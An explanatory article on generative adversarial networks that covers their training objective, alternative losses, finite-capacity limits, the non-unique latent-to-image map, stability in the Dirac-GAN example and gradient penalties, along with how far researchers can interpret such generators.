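# Generative adversarial networks: how they are trained and how far they can be explained

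## What a generative adversarial network is, and what explaining one would require

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that produces new data, most often images, resembling the data in a training set. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into a sample, such as a picture of a face. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and scores how likely each is to be real. Developers train the two together, using the discriminator's scores to steer the generator towards more convincing samples, and afterwards keep only the generator.

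A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. An image enters or leaves the network as a list of numbers, three per pixel for the amounts of red, green and blue. The calculation runs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function and passes the outcome to the next layer. What the network does depends on the weights. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) presented StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip company NVIDIA that has 26.2 million trainable numbers.

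Training sets a network's weights, and no person chooses them one by one. It starts from random weights and a loss, which is a formula for how badly the network did on some examples. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and how strongly. The program moves all the weights a little way in that direction, takes new examples and repeats. Developers write the loss, arrange the layers and gather the data.

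The loss usually compares the network's output with a known right answer. A generator's output has no such answer, because no particular face belongs to a given list of random numbers, so a GAN uses a second network to supply the loss.

### One round of training

The generator's input is the latent vector, a list of numbers that the program draws at random, commonly from a bell curve. In StyleGAN, the vector has 512 numbers, and the output is a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image, or about three million numbers. *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (2019) compares the latent vector to the genetic code of an image. The comparison is fair for the basic design, where the same vector always gives the same picture once the weights stop changing.

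*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) divides each round of training into two halves. In the first, only the discriminator changes. The program draws a batch of latent vectors, runs them through the generator, and takes an equal number of real images from the training set. For each image, the discriminator outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The program then adjusts the discriminator's weights so that the real images would score a little higher and the generated ones a little lower.

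The program then holds the discriminator's weights fixed and updates the generator's. It draws new latent vectors, generates images from them and scores the images with the discriminator. Because the discriminator is differentiable, the program can trace the gradient back through it to each pixel of a generated image, which gives the change to that pixel that would have raised the score. It then continues back through the generator to calculate a small correction to each weight, and the next round begins. Developers may update the discriminator several times for each generator update; Goodfellow and colleagues updated it once because that required the least computation.

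In this scheme the generator never receives a real image. Everything its weights encode about faces or churches comes through gradients from the discriminator, which also changes during training.

After training, the user generates a sample by drawing a latent vector and running the generator once. Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, describes the discriminator as a training device with no part in this sampling. Developers normally keep a generator whose weights are a running average over the course of training, because this average consistently outperforms the generator being trained, as Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026) observe in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*. The network a developer would have to explain is therefore usually one that was never itself trained against the discriminator.

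### Where GANs came from and where they stand

Ian Goodfellow and seven co-authors at the Université de Montréal introduced the method in June 2014. Neural networks were by then good at labelling images and speech, but generative models lagged because they required either probability calculations that were too hard to carry out exactly or long chains of random steps to draw samples. The new method avoided both. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, each side improving under pressure from the other. The comparison leaves out the gradient, which gives the generator information about how to alter each rejected sample. Their samples were small pictures of handwritten digits, faces and everyday objects, and they claimed only that these were competitive with the better models of the day. They also acknowledged a drawback, which is that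 a GAN yields samples but no explicit representation of the distribution behind them, and so no likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a given piece of data.

In December 2019, Voynov and Babenko still called GANs the top choice for generating images in their paper *RPGAN*. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the dominant approach to high-fidelity synthesis, according to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. A flow model, a close relative, learns the direction in which a noisy image should move at each moment to become a clean one. Mao and colleagues credit diffusion with steadier training, broader coverage of the data and more flexible control over the output. Training is steadier because the program adds the noise itself, so it can measure the network's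 error against a known answer, without a competing network.

Diffusion models are slower than GANs. A GAN needs one pass through the network, while the original version of the modern diffusion model took 1,000. Better samplers have since brought that down to tens, but the remaining gap has kept adversarial losses in use. In distillation, developers train a fast model to reproduce what a slow one does, and several of the recipes that Mao and colleagues survey add a discriminator. *StocBench* (2026) briefly describes one, adversarial diffusion distillation, in which the fast model's loss combines its distance from the slow model's samples with the discriminator's score. Because the loss includes the discriminator's score, the fast model's quality is not strictly limited by the slow model's. Chen points out that there are other routes to one-step generation, and researchers also still study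 GANs in the original sense. Since discriminators are still used even though GANs are no longer dominant, the question of what they add to a model's opacity is still relevant.

The phrase "adversarial training" has two meanings. In the GAN literature, and in the textbook on generative models by Lu (2026), it means training a model against a second model, which has its own weights and learns at the same time. In research on the reliability of classifiers, the adversary is a deliberate change to an input, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a classifier mislabel it. Adversarial training then means training the classifier to label the altered inputs correctly.

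### Four things a developer might have to explain

People who say nobody can explain a neural network and people who say they have explained one often have different questions in mind. For a generator, it helps to distinguish four of these questions.

One concerns what the developers trained the model to do. For most networks, the loss function shows this fairly directly. A GAN's loss also has a short, public formula, but training adjusts the generator's weights according to the discriminator's output, and nobody wrote down the discriminator's criteria. The aim is fairly described as producing samples that resemble the training data, but it is less clear that each round of training rewarded this. A discriminator might come to rely on some texture that no person would consider a mark of realism, and training would then adjust the generator to produce that texture.

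A developer might also have to explain the range of outputs that the model learned. Even ten thousand convincing faces do not show which faces the generator never produces. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of the "Helvetica scenario", in which too many latent vectors lead to the same output. The general name for missing kinds of data is mode dropping, and the extreme case, where only a few outputs remain, is mode collapse. The model provides no likelihood, so a developer cannot directly calculate how probable a particular real photograph is under the model. Developers usually rely instead on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network called Inception and measures the statistical difference between the two sets of features. A lower score is better. FID is useful for ranking models, and Nowinowski and Krawiec still use it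 as their primary measure, but a single score for a whole collection does not identify which faces are missing.

Another question is how the model's parts produce an output. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) raises it using pictures of churches. A good generator can put a door on a building but not on a tree. The network may contain internal variables that correspond to doors and trees, or it may contain only pixel patterns that don't represent objects. If it has a variable for doors, that variable may cause the door to appear or merely correlate with it. An explanation at this level has to identify the parts and show that they cause what appears in the image.

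The fourth question, what a change to the model will do, matters most to someone trying to repair a defect. The change could be to the latent vector, the weights or the design. Even the designers can be surprised by the result. Karras and colleagues had good reasons for their new generator design, but they learned what one step would do by testing it. They removed the layer through which the latent vector normally enters a generator, started the synthesis from a fixed array of learned numbers, and let the latent vector act only by adjusting the later layers. The FID improved from 5.34 to 5.07 on one collection of faces and hardly moved on another, from 4.85 to 4.88. They called it "quite remarkable" that the network produced meaningful results from so little input.

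Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A developer might find by trial that moving the latent vector in a certain direction adds glasses to a face. The developer can then predict the effect of that change without knowing how the network produces it. Similarly, a complete explanation of how the network generated one image of a church would not establish which churches it cannot generate.

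### Black boxes, or a good place to look inside

The claim that developers cannot explain their models is mostly about learned networks in general. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, made it at length in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He writes that ordinary software does what it does because a person programmed it to, but when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a specific or precise level why it chooses certain words over others. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". In a footnote, he says that developers control the basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, but that the mechanisms that emerge from these are poorly understood.

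Of the four questions, Amodei accepts that developers can answer much of the first, since they know what procedure they ran, but denies that they can answer the third. He also argues that not knowing the mechanism makes harmful behaviour hard to predict or rule out, which bears on the other two questions. He writes mainly about language models and does not discuss GANs, but his argument applies to a generator too, because it rests on the weights having been set by training, with or without an opponent. He recounts how researchers found readable parts in image-recognition networks before 2020 and, later, more than 30 million human-readable features in one of Anthropic's language models. He would bet on reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years. His company funds this research and hopes to profit from it, so he has as much reason to stress the progress as the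 ignorance.

Researchers who build and study GANs have said similar things about their own networks. Karras and colleagues wrote in 2018 that generators "continue to operate as black boxes". A year later, Voynov and Babenko found that people mostly used GANs as black-box instruments, without a complete understanding of how generation works. *Interpreting Generative Adversarial Networks for Interactive Image Generation* (2021) still reported too little understanding of how a random vector becomes a realistic image. Each of these remarks introduces a work that offers a way to see or steer what happens inside the network, so the researchers had some reason to emphasize how little was understood. They were all describing the generator's inner workings, and none of them blamed the adversarial game.

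David Bau, lead author of *GAN Dissection* and then a doctoral student at MIT, shared the complaint but was more hopeful. In a February 2019 interview for TechTalks' *Explainable AI*, he called GANs "completely opaque systems". HeChose to study them because, as he told MIT Technology Review (*A neural network can learn to organize the world it sees*, 2019), a network's attempt to re-create the visual world offered a chance to find out what it had learned.

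Part of his case is that a GAN learns from pictures without labels. In Route Fifty's *Unlocking the black box of AI reasoning*, he argued that an algorithm can manage this in only two ways, by memorising images pixel by pixel or by breaking scenes into parts as people do. If the parts turn up inside the network, no person put them there by labelling. (Whether those two ways exhaust the possibilities is open to doubt; a network could presumably do some of each.)

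A generator's output also makes it easier to explain. A classifier that returns the word "church" may have relied on almost anything in the photograph, whereas a generator has to put every door and tree somewhere. Bau and colleagues point out that any internal layer from which the rest of the network can finish the picture must already contain the information about every visible object, so the only question left is how that layer encodes it. And since the network makes the picture in a single pass, a researcher can stop the calculation halfway, alter some numbers, let it finish and compare the result with the original image. A diffusion model runs its network many times to make one image, so it has no single halfway point.

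These advantages are real, but it is not clear how many of them come from adversarial training. Any network that turns a random vector into a picture in one pass would offer most of them, whatever its training loss. So if GANs are readable, the discriminator may have little to do with it, just as it has little to do with their opacity.

Bau's group found internal units that matched trees and doors, and could remove trees from a picture by switching some of those units off. He thought this hinted that networks might in some ways become easier to understand as they become more capable, contrary to the common belief that one comes at the expense of the other, but said that a single observation proved nothing yet. The networks of that period were also small. The diffusion model FLUX.1, which Mao and colleagues cite as an example of present scale, has 12 billion parameters, more than 400 times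 as many as StyleGAN's generator. Hendrik Strobelt, who worked with Bau on the project, was more guarded about what they could do with their findings. "We're still more observing than acting," he told TechTalks.

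## Writing the objective: what it fixes and what it leaves open

Every round of GAN training makes two updates, and in the original design both act on a single formula. Goodfellow and colleagues call it the value function, V. The discriminator's update raises V and the generator's update lowers it:

V(D, G) = (average over real images x of log D(x)) + (average over latent vectors z of log(1 − D(G(z))))

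D(x) is the discriminator's output for an image x, a number between 0 and 1, and G(z) is the image that the generator makes from the latent vector z. The logarithms are natural. Since the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, V is at most zero, and the discriminator raises it toward zero by giving real images outputs near 1 and generated images outputs near 0. Confident mistakes lower V the most. For example, a real image with an output of 0.4 contributes −0.9 to the first average, while one with an output of 0.01 contributes −4.6. The generator's weights affect only the second average, and V falls when the generator makes images that the discriminator gives higher outputs.

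### What the formula rewards

To work out where this contest leads, Goodfellow and colleagues first held the generator fixed and looked for the discriminator that makes V as large as possible. Take one particular image x. Write p_data(x) for its probability in the real data and p_g(x) for the probability that the generator produces it. Its contribution to V is

p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))

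A discriminator of unlimited flexibility can choose D(x) separately for every image. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives p_data(x)/D(x) = p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)), which rearranges to

best D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

When half the images in a batch are real, this is the fraction of x's appearances that are real. It equals 0.5 for any image that the generator produces exactly as often as it appears in the data.

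The next step is to put this best discriminator back into V and see what remains for the generator to lower. Let m(x) be the average of p_data(x) and p_g(x). The best D(x) is then p_data(x)/2m(x), and 1 − D(x) is p_g(x)/2m(x), so each logarithm splits into −log 2 and the logarithm of a ratio to m. The average of log(p/m), taken over samples from p, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) of p from m, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Adding up the pieces gives

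V = −log 4 + KL(p_data, m) + KL(p_g, m)

Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The generator can therefore reach its lowest value, −log 4 (about −1.386), only when p_g = p_data.

A case with only two possible images, A and B, shows the numbers:

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
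| Probability under the generator | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Best discriminator output | 0.357 | 0.833 |

The generator makes A too often, so an A is more likely to be generated than real. V is 0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 = −1.183. This is 0.203 above the minimum, and half of that gap is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, about 0.102 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence can be at most log 2, or 0.693, which it reaches when the two distributions do not overlap.

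The derivation assumes that the discriminator is re-optimized whenever the generator changes. Suppose the developer instead froze its outputs at 0.357 for A and 0.833 for B and trained the generator to minimize V. The generator would then produce only B, because B has the higher output, and its divergence from the data would be 0.216, about twice what it was at the start. This is a two-image version of the Helvetica scenario, which Goodfellow and colleagues expected from training the generator too much between discriminator updates.

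### Choosing a loss

Goodfellow and colleagues already advised against using V unchanged to train the generator. Early in training, the generated images are poor and the discriminator gives them outputs near 0. The discriminator computes each output by squashing a raw score, which can be any number, into the range from 0 to 1. When the output is 0.01, a small rise in the raw score changes log(1 − D) by only a hundredth of that rise, so the generator receives almost no gradient when its images are worst. The remedy, called the non-saturating loss, is to train the generator to raise log D(G(z)), which changes by 0.99 of the same rise.

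The two losses have the same fixed point, but training approaches it differently under each. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, reports that in practice the original loss is very unstable and the non-saturating one more stable. However, the derivation above does not describe the generator's steps under the non-saturating loss, because they do not descend the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Jolicoeur-Martineau also cites a proof that when the discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly, the non-saturating gradient does not vanish but becomes volatile.

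The Jensen-Shannon divergence also doesn't measure how far apart two distributions are when they don't overlap. Suppose every real sample is the number 0 and the generator always outputs 3. The distributions don't overlap, so the divergence is at its maximum of 0.693. If the generator moves closer, to 1, the divergence stays at 0.693, and it drops to zero only when the output is exactly 0. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) gives such jumps as the motive for the Wasserstein GAN. Perfect separation of real and generated samples is not unusual for images, because high resolution and a large discriminator make it easier.

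Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou proposed using the Wasserstein distance in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017). It is also called the earth mover's distance because it treats a distribution as a heap of earth. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) defines it as the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance. In the example with numbers, it falls from 3 to 1 after the generator's move, so its gradient points in the right direction. In the example with two images, 0.4 of the probability has to move from A to B. *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* (2019) points out that the distance is well defined however little the two distributions overlap.

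A discriminator can estimate this distance because of a mathematical result called the Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality. The distance equals the largest possible gap between a function's average on real samples and its average on generated ones, among functions whose output never changes faster than their input. The discriminator supplies that function and now outputs a raw score, without a logarithm or squashing. Papers in this line of work call it the critic because it no longer classifies.

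Without the limit on how fast the score may change, the discriminator could widen the gap without bound by multiplying its scores. *Wasserstein GAN* enforced the limit by clipping every weight to a fixed range after each update. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) quotes the paper as calling this "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Training is slow if the range is too wide, and the gradients vanish if it is too narrow. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* replaced the clipping with a gradient penalty, which later GANs also used with other losses.

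The Wasserstein loss also gives the developer a more informative number to watch. *Wasserstein GAN* found that in ordinary GAN training, the discriminator's loss can stay at zero whether the samples are meaningful or have collapsed to one nonsensical image. With the Wasserstein loss, the discriminator's loss estimates the distance between the real and generated distributions, up to a constant factor. The paper adds that the discriminator's limited capacity makes it hard to know how close the estimate is.

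Jolicoeur-Martineau's own proposal is based on the scores the discriminator gives real images. In V, the generator's update raises the discriminator's outputs for generated images but leaves those for real images unchanged. After a successful update, the discriminator may rate every image as almost certainly real, although half of each batch is generated. If all the images look equally real, it should output 0.5 for each. Likewise, as the Jensen-Shannon divergence shrinks from its maximum to zero, the best discriminator's outputs rise from 0 to 0.5 for generated images and fall from 1 to 0.5 for real ones. A practical worry is that once the discriminator classifies the real images perfectly, they drop out of its gradient and it learns nothing more about them.

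The relativistic loss therefore scores images in pairs. The program takes one real and one generated image, subtracts the generated image's raw score from the real one's, and squashes the difference into a probability that the real image is more realistic. Raw scores of 3 and 1 give 0.88, as do 13 and 11. The discriminator's update raises this probability and the generator's lowers it. Leaving out the squashing and the logarithm gives the Wasserstein form, a special case of the relativistic one. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments, relativistic GANs were more stable than standard ones. A variant that compares each image's score with the average score of the opposite kind learned to make plausible 256-by-256-pixel images from only 2,011 examples, which the standard GAN could not do.

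Pairing may also protect variety. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) attributes mode dropping to the single boundary that an ordinary discriminator can draw between all real and all generated images. The generator lowers its loss by moving its samples just past that boundary, wherever along it they land. When the discriminator compares each generated image with a real one, there is in effect a boundary near every real image, so crowding all the samples into one place no longer gives the generator a low loss.

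They tested this on a collection of 1,000 equally common kinds of image composed from handwritten digits, using a separate classifier to count the kinds each generator produced. With the same small networks and gradient penalties, the classic loss yielded 693 kinds and the relativistic loss yielded all 1,000. This comparison isolates the effect of the loss, but only for small networks and an artificial collection of images. Without the gradient penalty on generated images, training diverged under both losses.

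All of these losses have the same ideal end point, a generator whose distribution equals that of the data, but they produce different gradients during training. How much the choice matters is uncertain, because a large comparison by Lucic and colleagues (2017), which Jolicoeur-Martineau cites, found that the alternatives available then did not consistently improve on the original.

### Networks of finite size

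The theorem that p_g = p_data at the optimum assumes unlimited capacity. The proof that training reaches this optimum also assumes that the discriminator reaches its best state before every generator update, and that training adjusts the generator's probabilities directly, as if it could make one image slightly more common and leave all others unchanged. In practice, training adjusts the generator's weights, and each weight affects many images. Goodfellow and colleagues admitted that this removes the guarantee and relied instead on how well neural networks perform in practice.

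The program has only a finite set of photographs, not p_data itself, so a perfect solution would reproduce exactly those photographs. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in the ByteDance paper *Adversarial Flow Models* that both GANs and flow models would do this with infinite capacity and perfect optimisation. Models make new images because their capacity is finite. Measured against the objective on the training set, every new face is an error. The architecture and the course of training determine which of these errors the generator makes, and neither appears in the objective.

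*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens to the theory when the discriminator and the data are finite. It compares a bell curve in many dimensions with a set of samples drawn from it. For any practical number of samples, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two is at its maximum, and the Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1. A developer who measured these distances from samples would therefore wrongly rate a generator that had memorised the training set as almost perfect and one that had learned the true distribution as bad.

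Arora and colleagues argue that GANs avoid this problem only because they never minimise those distances. Training instead minimises the largest difference that a discriminator of the given size can detect, which they call the neural net distance. This distance, measured on the training examples, comes close to its value for the full data once there are enough examples, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in the discriminator. The Wasserstein GAN also minimises a neural net distance, not the Wasserstein distance it is named after. The objective therefore depends on both the formula and the differences that a particular discriminator network can represent.

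Because this distance is weaker, a generator can score well with limited variety. Arora and colleagues proved that a generator can hold a discriminator with p weights to a small advantage ε while producing only about p/ε² different images, ignoring a constant and logarithmic factors. The generator's score depends on averages of the discriminator's output. A given size allows only a limited number of substantially different discriminators, so one large random sample of real images gives nearly the right average for all of them. A generator that only reproduced that sample would therefore leave any of these discriminators with little advantage. Giving the discriminator more training images would not help, because the limit comes from its number of weights.

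The discriminator of StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, has 24 million weights by Huang and colleagues' count. With an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4 billion images, far more than a typical training set contains. Fewer images might also pass, but the theorem does not show this, so it does not explain why some generators collapse to a handful of faces. It does show that a generator can reduce the discriminator to guessing without producing the full variety of images, so developers have to test for variety separately. Arora and colleagues add that if human vision is also something like a network of moderate size, a generator that meets this weaker standard can still look realistic to people without having learned the true distribution.

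Finite networks also make it uncertain whether the game has an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, whatever pair of fixed moves is chosen, at least one player could do better by switching, and similar examples exist for small GANs. Arora and colleagues showed that a mixture of enough generators always comes close to an equilibrium in which the discriminator can only guess. They also showed that one larger network can imitate the mixture, using roughly p² weights if each original generator has p. They tested a small mixture of five generators and five discriminators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The mixture raised the Inception Score, an older quality measure on which higher is better, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN with five times the weights reached 7.34, so size alone did not account for the gain. The theoretical results concern only whether an equilibrium exists,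 and Arora and colleagues stress that ordinary training may still fail to find it.

### The same images from different maps

Even if training overcame all these obstacles and the generator matched the data exactly, the objective would not determine which output belongs to each latent vector. This assignment is the transport map, and V depends on it only through the distribution of outputs it produces.

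In a simple example, the latent vector is a single number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the data are uniform over the same range. The generator G(z) = z reproduces the data distribution exactly. So does G(z) = 1 − z, which maps low latents to high outputs. A third generator, G(z) = 1 − |2z − 1|, also reproduces it, but rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0, so nearly every output comes from two different latents. For all three generators, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and V is −1.386.

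Real generators have far more freedom. If the entries of a latent vector are drawn independently from the same bell curve centered at zero, rotating the vector doesn't change its distribution. Applying one fixed rotation to every latent vector before it entered the generator would therefore change the picture each vector produces but not the overall distribution of pictures. A first layer that multiplies the whole vector by its weights can incorporate the rotation exactly by changing those weights. The objective therefore doesn't determine what, say, the 17th of StyleGAN's 512 latent numbers controls, and two equally good generators can use that number for unrelated things.

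Lin and colleagues contrast this with other ways of training. A flow model has a single correct answer, set by the developer's rule for mixing noise and data. A language model that predicts the next word gets its target probabilities from the training text. A GAN has infinitely many correct maps, and the one it learns depends on its initial weights and on randomness during training. This freedom arises because the loss compares only whole distributions. Any loss that did only this would leave the map open, with or without a discriminator, but among the common methods only GANs do.

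Lin and colleagues' demonstration uses one-dimensional data drawn from a mixture of bell curves, so that a plot can show the entire map. Ordinary GANs starting from different random weights learned different maps. Flow matching learned a fixed map but made large errors when it had only a few steps. When they added a penalty to the GAN's generator loss, the GAN learned the same map from every starting point they tried.

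The penalty is the average squared distance between each output and its own latent vector:

penalty = average over z of ‖G(z) − z‖² / n

Here n is the number of entries in the vector. For the uniform example, the penalty is 0 for G(z) = z, 1/6 for the map that climbs and descends, and 1/3 for G(z) = 1 − z, so it favours G(z) = z. More generally, Brenier's theorem guarantees that exactly one map turns the latent distribution into the data distribution with the lowest average squared distance, provided the latent distribution is spread out smoothly, as a bell curve is. In one dimension, this map preserves order, so the lowest latents go to the lowest data values. The discriminator trains the generator to match the data distribution, and the penalty selects among the maps that do so.

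The two terms conflict. Taken alone, the penalty is smallest when the generator returns its input noise unchanged. If the penalty's weight is too large, the generator moves towards that solution and its distribution no longer matches the data, but if the weight is too small, training gets stuck in poor solutions. Lin and colleagues therefore start with a substantial weight and reduce it as training proceeds. In one test on the photograph collection ImageNet, a constant weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, and reducing the weight gradually from 0.2 to 0.01 gave 8.51. They also had to rescale the gradient coming from the discriminator, because its size varies with the discriminator's design and during training. That size hardly matters in an ordinary GAN, but here it sets the balance between the two terms.

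The penalty adds almost no computation, but it requires the output and its latent vector to have the same number of entries, because the distance between them is otherwise undefined. For ImageNet, Lin and colleagues generate each picture in a compressed form of 4,096 numbers, so the latent vector also needs 4,096 entries, eight times as many as StyleGAN's. Their method uses nearly twice as much training computation as a rival one-step method, but they attribute the difference to the discriminator and its gradient penalties, which any GAN of this kind would need.

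Lin and colleagues believe that the free choice of map is a main reason why GANs are hard to train, since the generator can keep drifting from one valid map to another. Their GAN diverged on ImageNet without the penalty, which fits this explanation. But the penalty also gives the generator a fixed target that doesn't depend on the discriminator, and this might steady training even if drifting between maps is not the problem. Huang and colleagues trained GANs stably without constraining the map, so a free choice of map does not by itself prevent stable training. They used convolutional networks, whereas Lin and colleagues used a transformer.

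The map is also less repeatable on real photographs than in one dimension. When Lin and colleagues gave the same latent vectors to several of their ImageNet models, the backgrounds usually agreed, for instance in whether the sky behind an eagle was blue or white, but the details differed. They attributed the differences to the models' different sizes, the randomness of training and the penalty's lower weight towards the end of training. Because the models differed in size or number of steps, the comparison does not show how closely two runs of the same design would agree.

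Where the map is repeatable, it explains part of a generator's behaviour. A latent vector leads to one picture rather than another because this assignment keeps the total squared distance low. A developer could also retrain the model and expect the same latent vector to give much the same picture. But this explanation has little to do with the content of the picture, because squared distance treats every number in the compressed image alike, whether a change affects a door or a patch of sky.

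The objective also leaves the calculation inside the network unexplained. Two networks can implement the same map with different weights. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same. This ambiguity is common to all neural networks, whether or not they are trained adversarially. The objective also leaves open which map the generator learns. This is an additional obstacle, but it mostly affects whether an explanation carries over from one training run to the next. A researcher can still study how the units work in a single finished generator, whatever map it learned.

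When Lin and colleagues examined their own networks, much remained unexplained. They converted the internal numbers at each layer into images and found clear pictures only in the later layers. In their deepest model, which had 112 layers, many of the middle layers appeared to contribute very little, yet the added depth improved the FID. They concede that the images may not show everything those layers do.

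## Running the training: keeping two networks in balance

The convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its best state before every generator update. This would take far too much computation, and a discriminator trained to its limit on a finite set of photographs would memorise them. In practice, the program gives each network a few small updates in turn, so the generator always learns from a discriminator that is partly out of date.

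### The alternating algorithm

Goodfellow and colleagues set out the procedure as a loop:

1. Draw m latent vectors and m real images.
2. Average log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z))) over this batch, compute the gradient for the discriminator's weights, and move them a small step up the gradient.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the discriminator has had k updates.
4. Draw m new latent vectors, average log(1 − D(G(z))) over them, and move the generator's weights a small step down the gradient.
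5. Return to step 1.

*Cross-Domain Adversarial Augmentation* (2026), which applies GANs to medical images and handwritten Bangla numerals, still gives the same algorithm. But many modern GANs use a non-saturating or relativistic loss in step 4 and subtract a gradient penalty in step 2.

The developer must choose several numbers for the loop, including the update ratio, k, and the learning rate. A higher k gives the generator a better-informed discriminator, but each round takes more computation, and the discriminator may separate real from generated images so completely that its gradient is of little use. The learning rate sets the length of each step. Huang and colleagues list a single rate, which falls from 0.0002 to 0.00005 on most of their datasets. *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) updates the two networks equally often but gives the discriminator a rate ten times the generator's.

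The developer also chooses how much earlier steps influence the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into weight changes. Momentum adds part of the previous updates to the current one, which usually speeds up ordinary training, but both teams set it to zero. How long past gradient sizes influence the optimiser also matters, since Huang and colleagues ran into instability on ImageNet when they lengthened this period to a value common in diffusion training.

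### A GAN with two adjustable numbers

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) introduces the Dirac-GAN, a GAN small enough to work out by hand. It is named after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability at one point. The data consist of a single point at 0, and the generator always outputs the number θ. The discriminator gives a point x the raw score ψx. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0, where the generator's output matches the data and the discriminator scores every point 0.

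With the original loss, the value function is

V = −log 2 − log(1 + e^(ψθ))

Let h be the learning rate and s the discriminator's output for the generated point, between 0 and 1. One update of each network then gives

change in θ = h · s · ψ

change in ψ = −h · s · θ

Near the equilibrium, s is about 1/2, and the equations become linear. Their behaviour depends on two numbers called eigenvalues. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the system moves away from the equilibrium (if positive) or towards it (if negative), and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the eigenvalues are ±i/2, whose real part is zero, so the pair (θ, ψ) circles the equilibrium without approaching it. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant from any starting point.

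Steps of finite length make this worse if both networks update at once. With h = 0.2 and a starting point of θ = 0.1 and ψ = 0, the first update leaves θ at 0.1 and lowers ψ to −0.01, so the generated point now scores below the real one. The second moves θ to 0.099 and ψ to −0.02. After about 16 steps the generator has almost reached the data point, but the discriminator is at its steepest, with ψ near −0.108, and the generator overshoots to the other side. Each step follows the tangent of a circle and so ends slightly outside it, which increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1%. A full lap takes about 63 steps and ends at a distance of 0.137 from the equilibrium, up from 0.1 at the start.

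If the networks take turns updating, as in the algorithm above, they stop drifting outward but keep circling. Extra discriminator updates only make them circle faster, until the steps become so large that training diverges. Separate learning rates did not help either when Mescheder and colleagues tried them. Momentum would push the networks outward, because by the time the optimiser adds an earlier step, the direction of that step points partly away from the centre of the circle.

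The problem arises from the discriminator when the generator reaches the target, θ = 0. The real and generated points then coincide, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart and the gradient of its loss with respect to ψ is zero. But if ψ is not already zero, the generator still receives a gradient and moves away from the target.

Whether this applies to images depends on how the data are distributed. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that GAN training converges near the equilibrium when both distributions are spread smoothly over the whole space. But photographs probably occupy only a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values. A discriminator can be flat along that surface and steep in the directions leading off it, where no real images correct the slope. Mescheder and colleagues argue that this produces the same instability as in the Dirac-GAN.

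### Gradient penalties

Their remedy is to charge the discriminator for being steep where the data are. The R1 penalty is

R1 = (γ/2) × (average over real images of ‖∇D(x)‖²)

Here D(x) is the raw score, ∇D(x) is its gradient with respect to the image's pixels, and γ sets the penalty's strength. R2 is the same formula averaged over generated images. The discriminator's update now raises V minus the penalty.

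In the Dirac-GAN the slope is ψ everywhere, so both penalties equal γψ²/2. They add a term −hγψ to the discriminator's update, which pulls the slope towards zero even when real and generated points coincide. The eigenvalues now solve

λ² + γλ + 1/4 = 0

At γ = 0.5 the eigenvalues are −0.25 ± 0.43i. Their real part is negative, so the pair of parameters spirals inward. With simultaneous steps and h = 0.2, the squared distance shrinks by about 9% a step on average. From the same starting point as before, 63 steps bring the pair to a distance of about 0.004.

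The strength of the penalty has to be right, even in this tiny system:

| γ | Long-run change in squared distance per step, at h = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1% |
| 0.05 | 0% |
| 0.5 | −9% |
| 1 | −19% |
| 5 | −2% |

When γ is below 0.05, the penalty is too weak to offset the outward drift caused by the finite steps. The rotation disappears at γ = 1. When γ is well above 1, the penalty flattens the discriminator so quickly that the generator receives almost no gradient.

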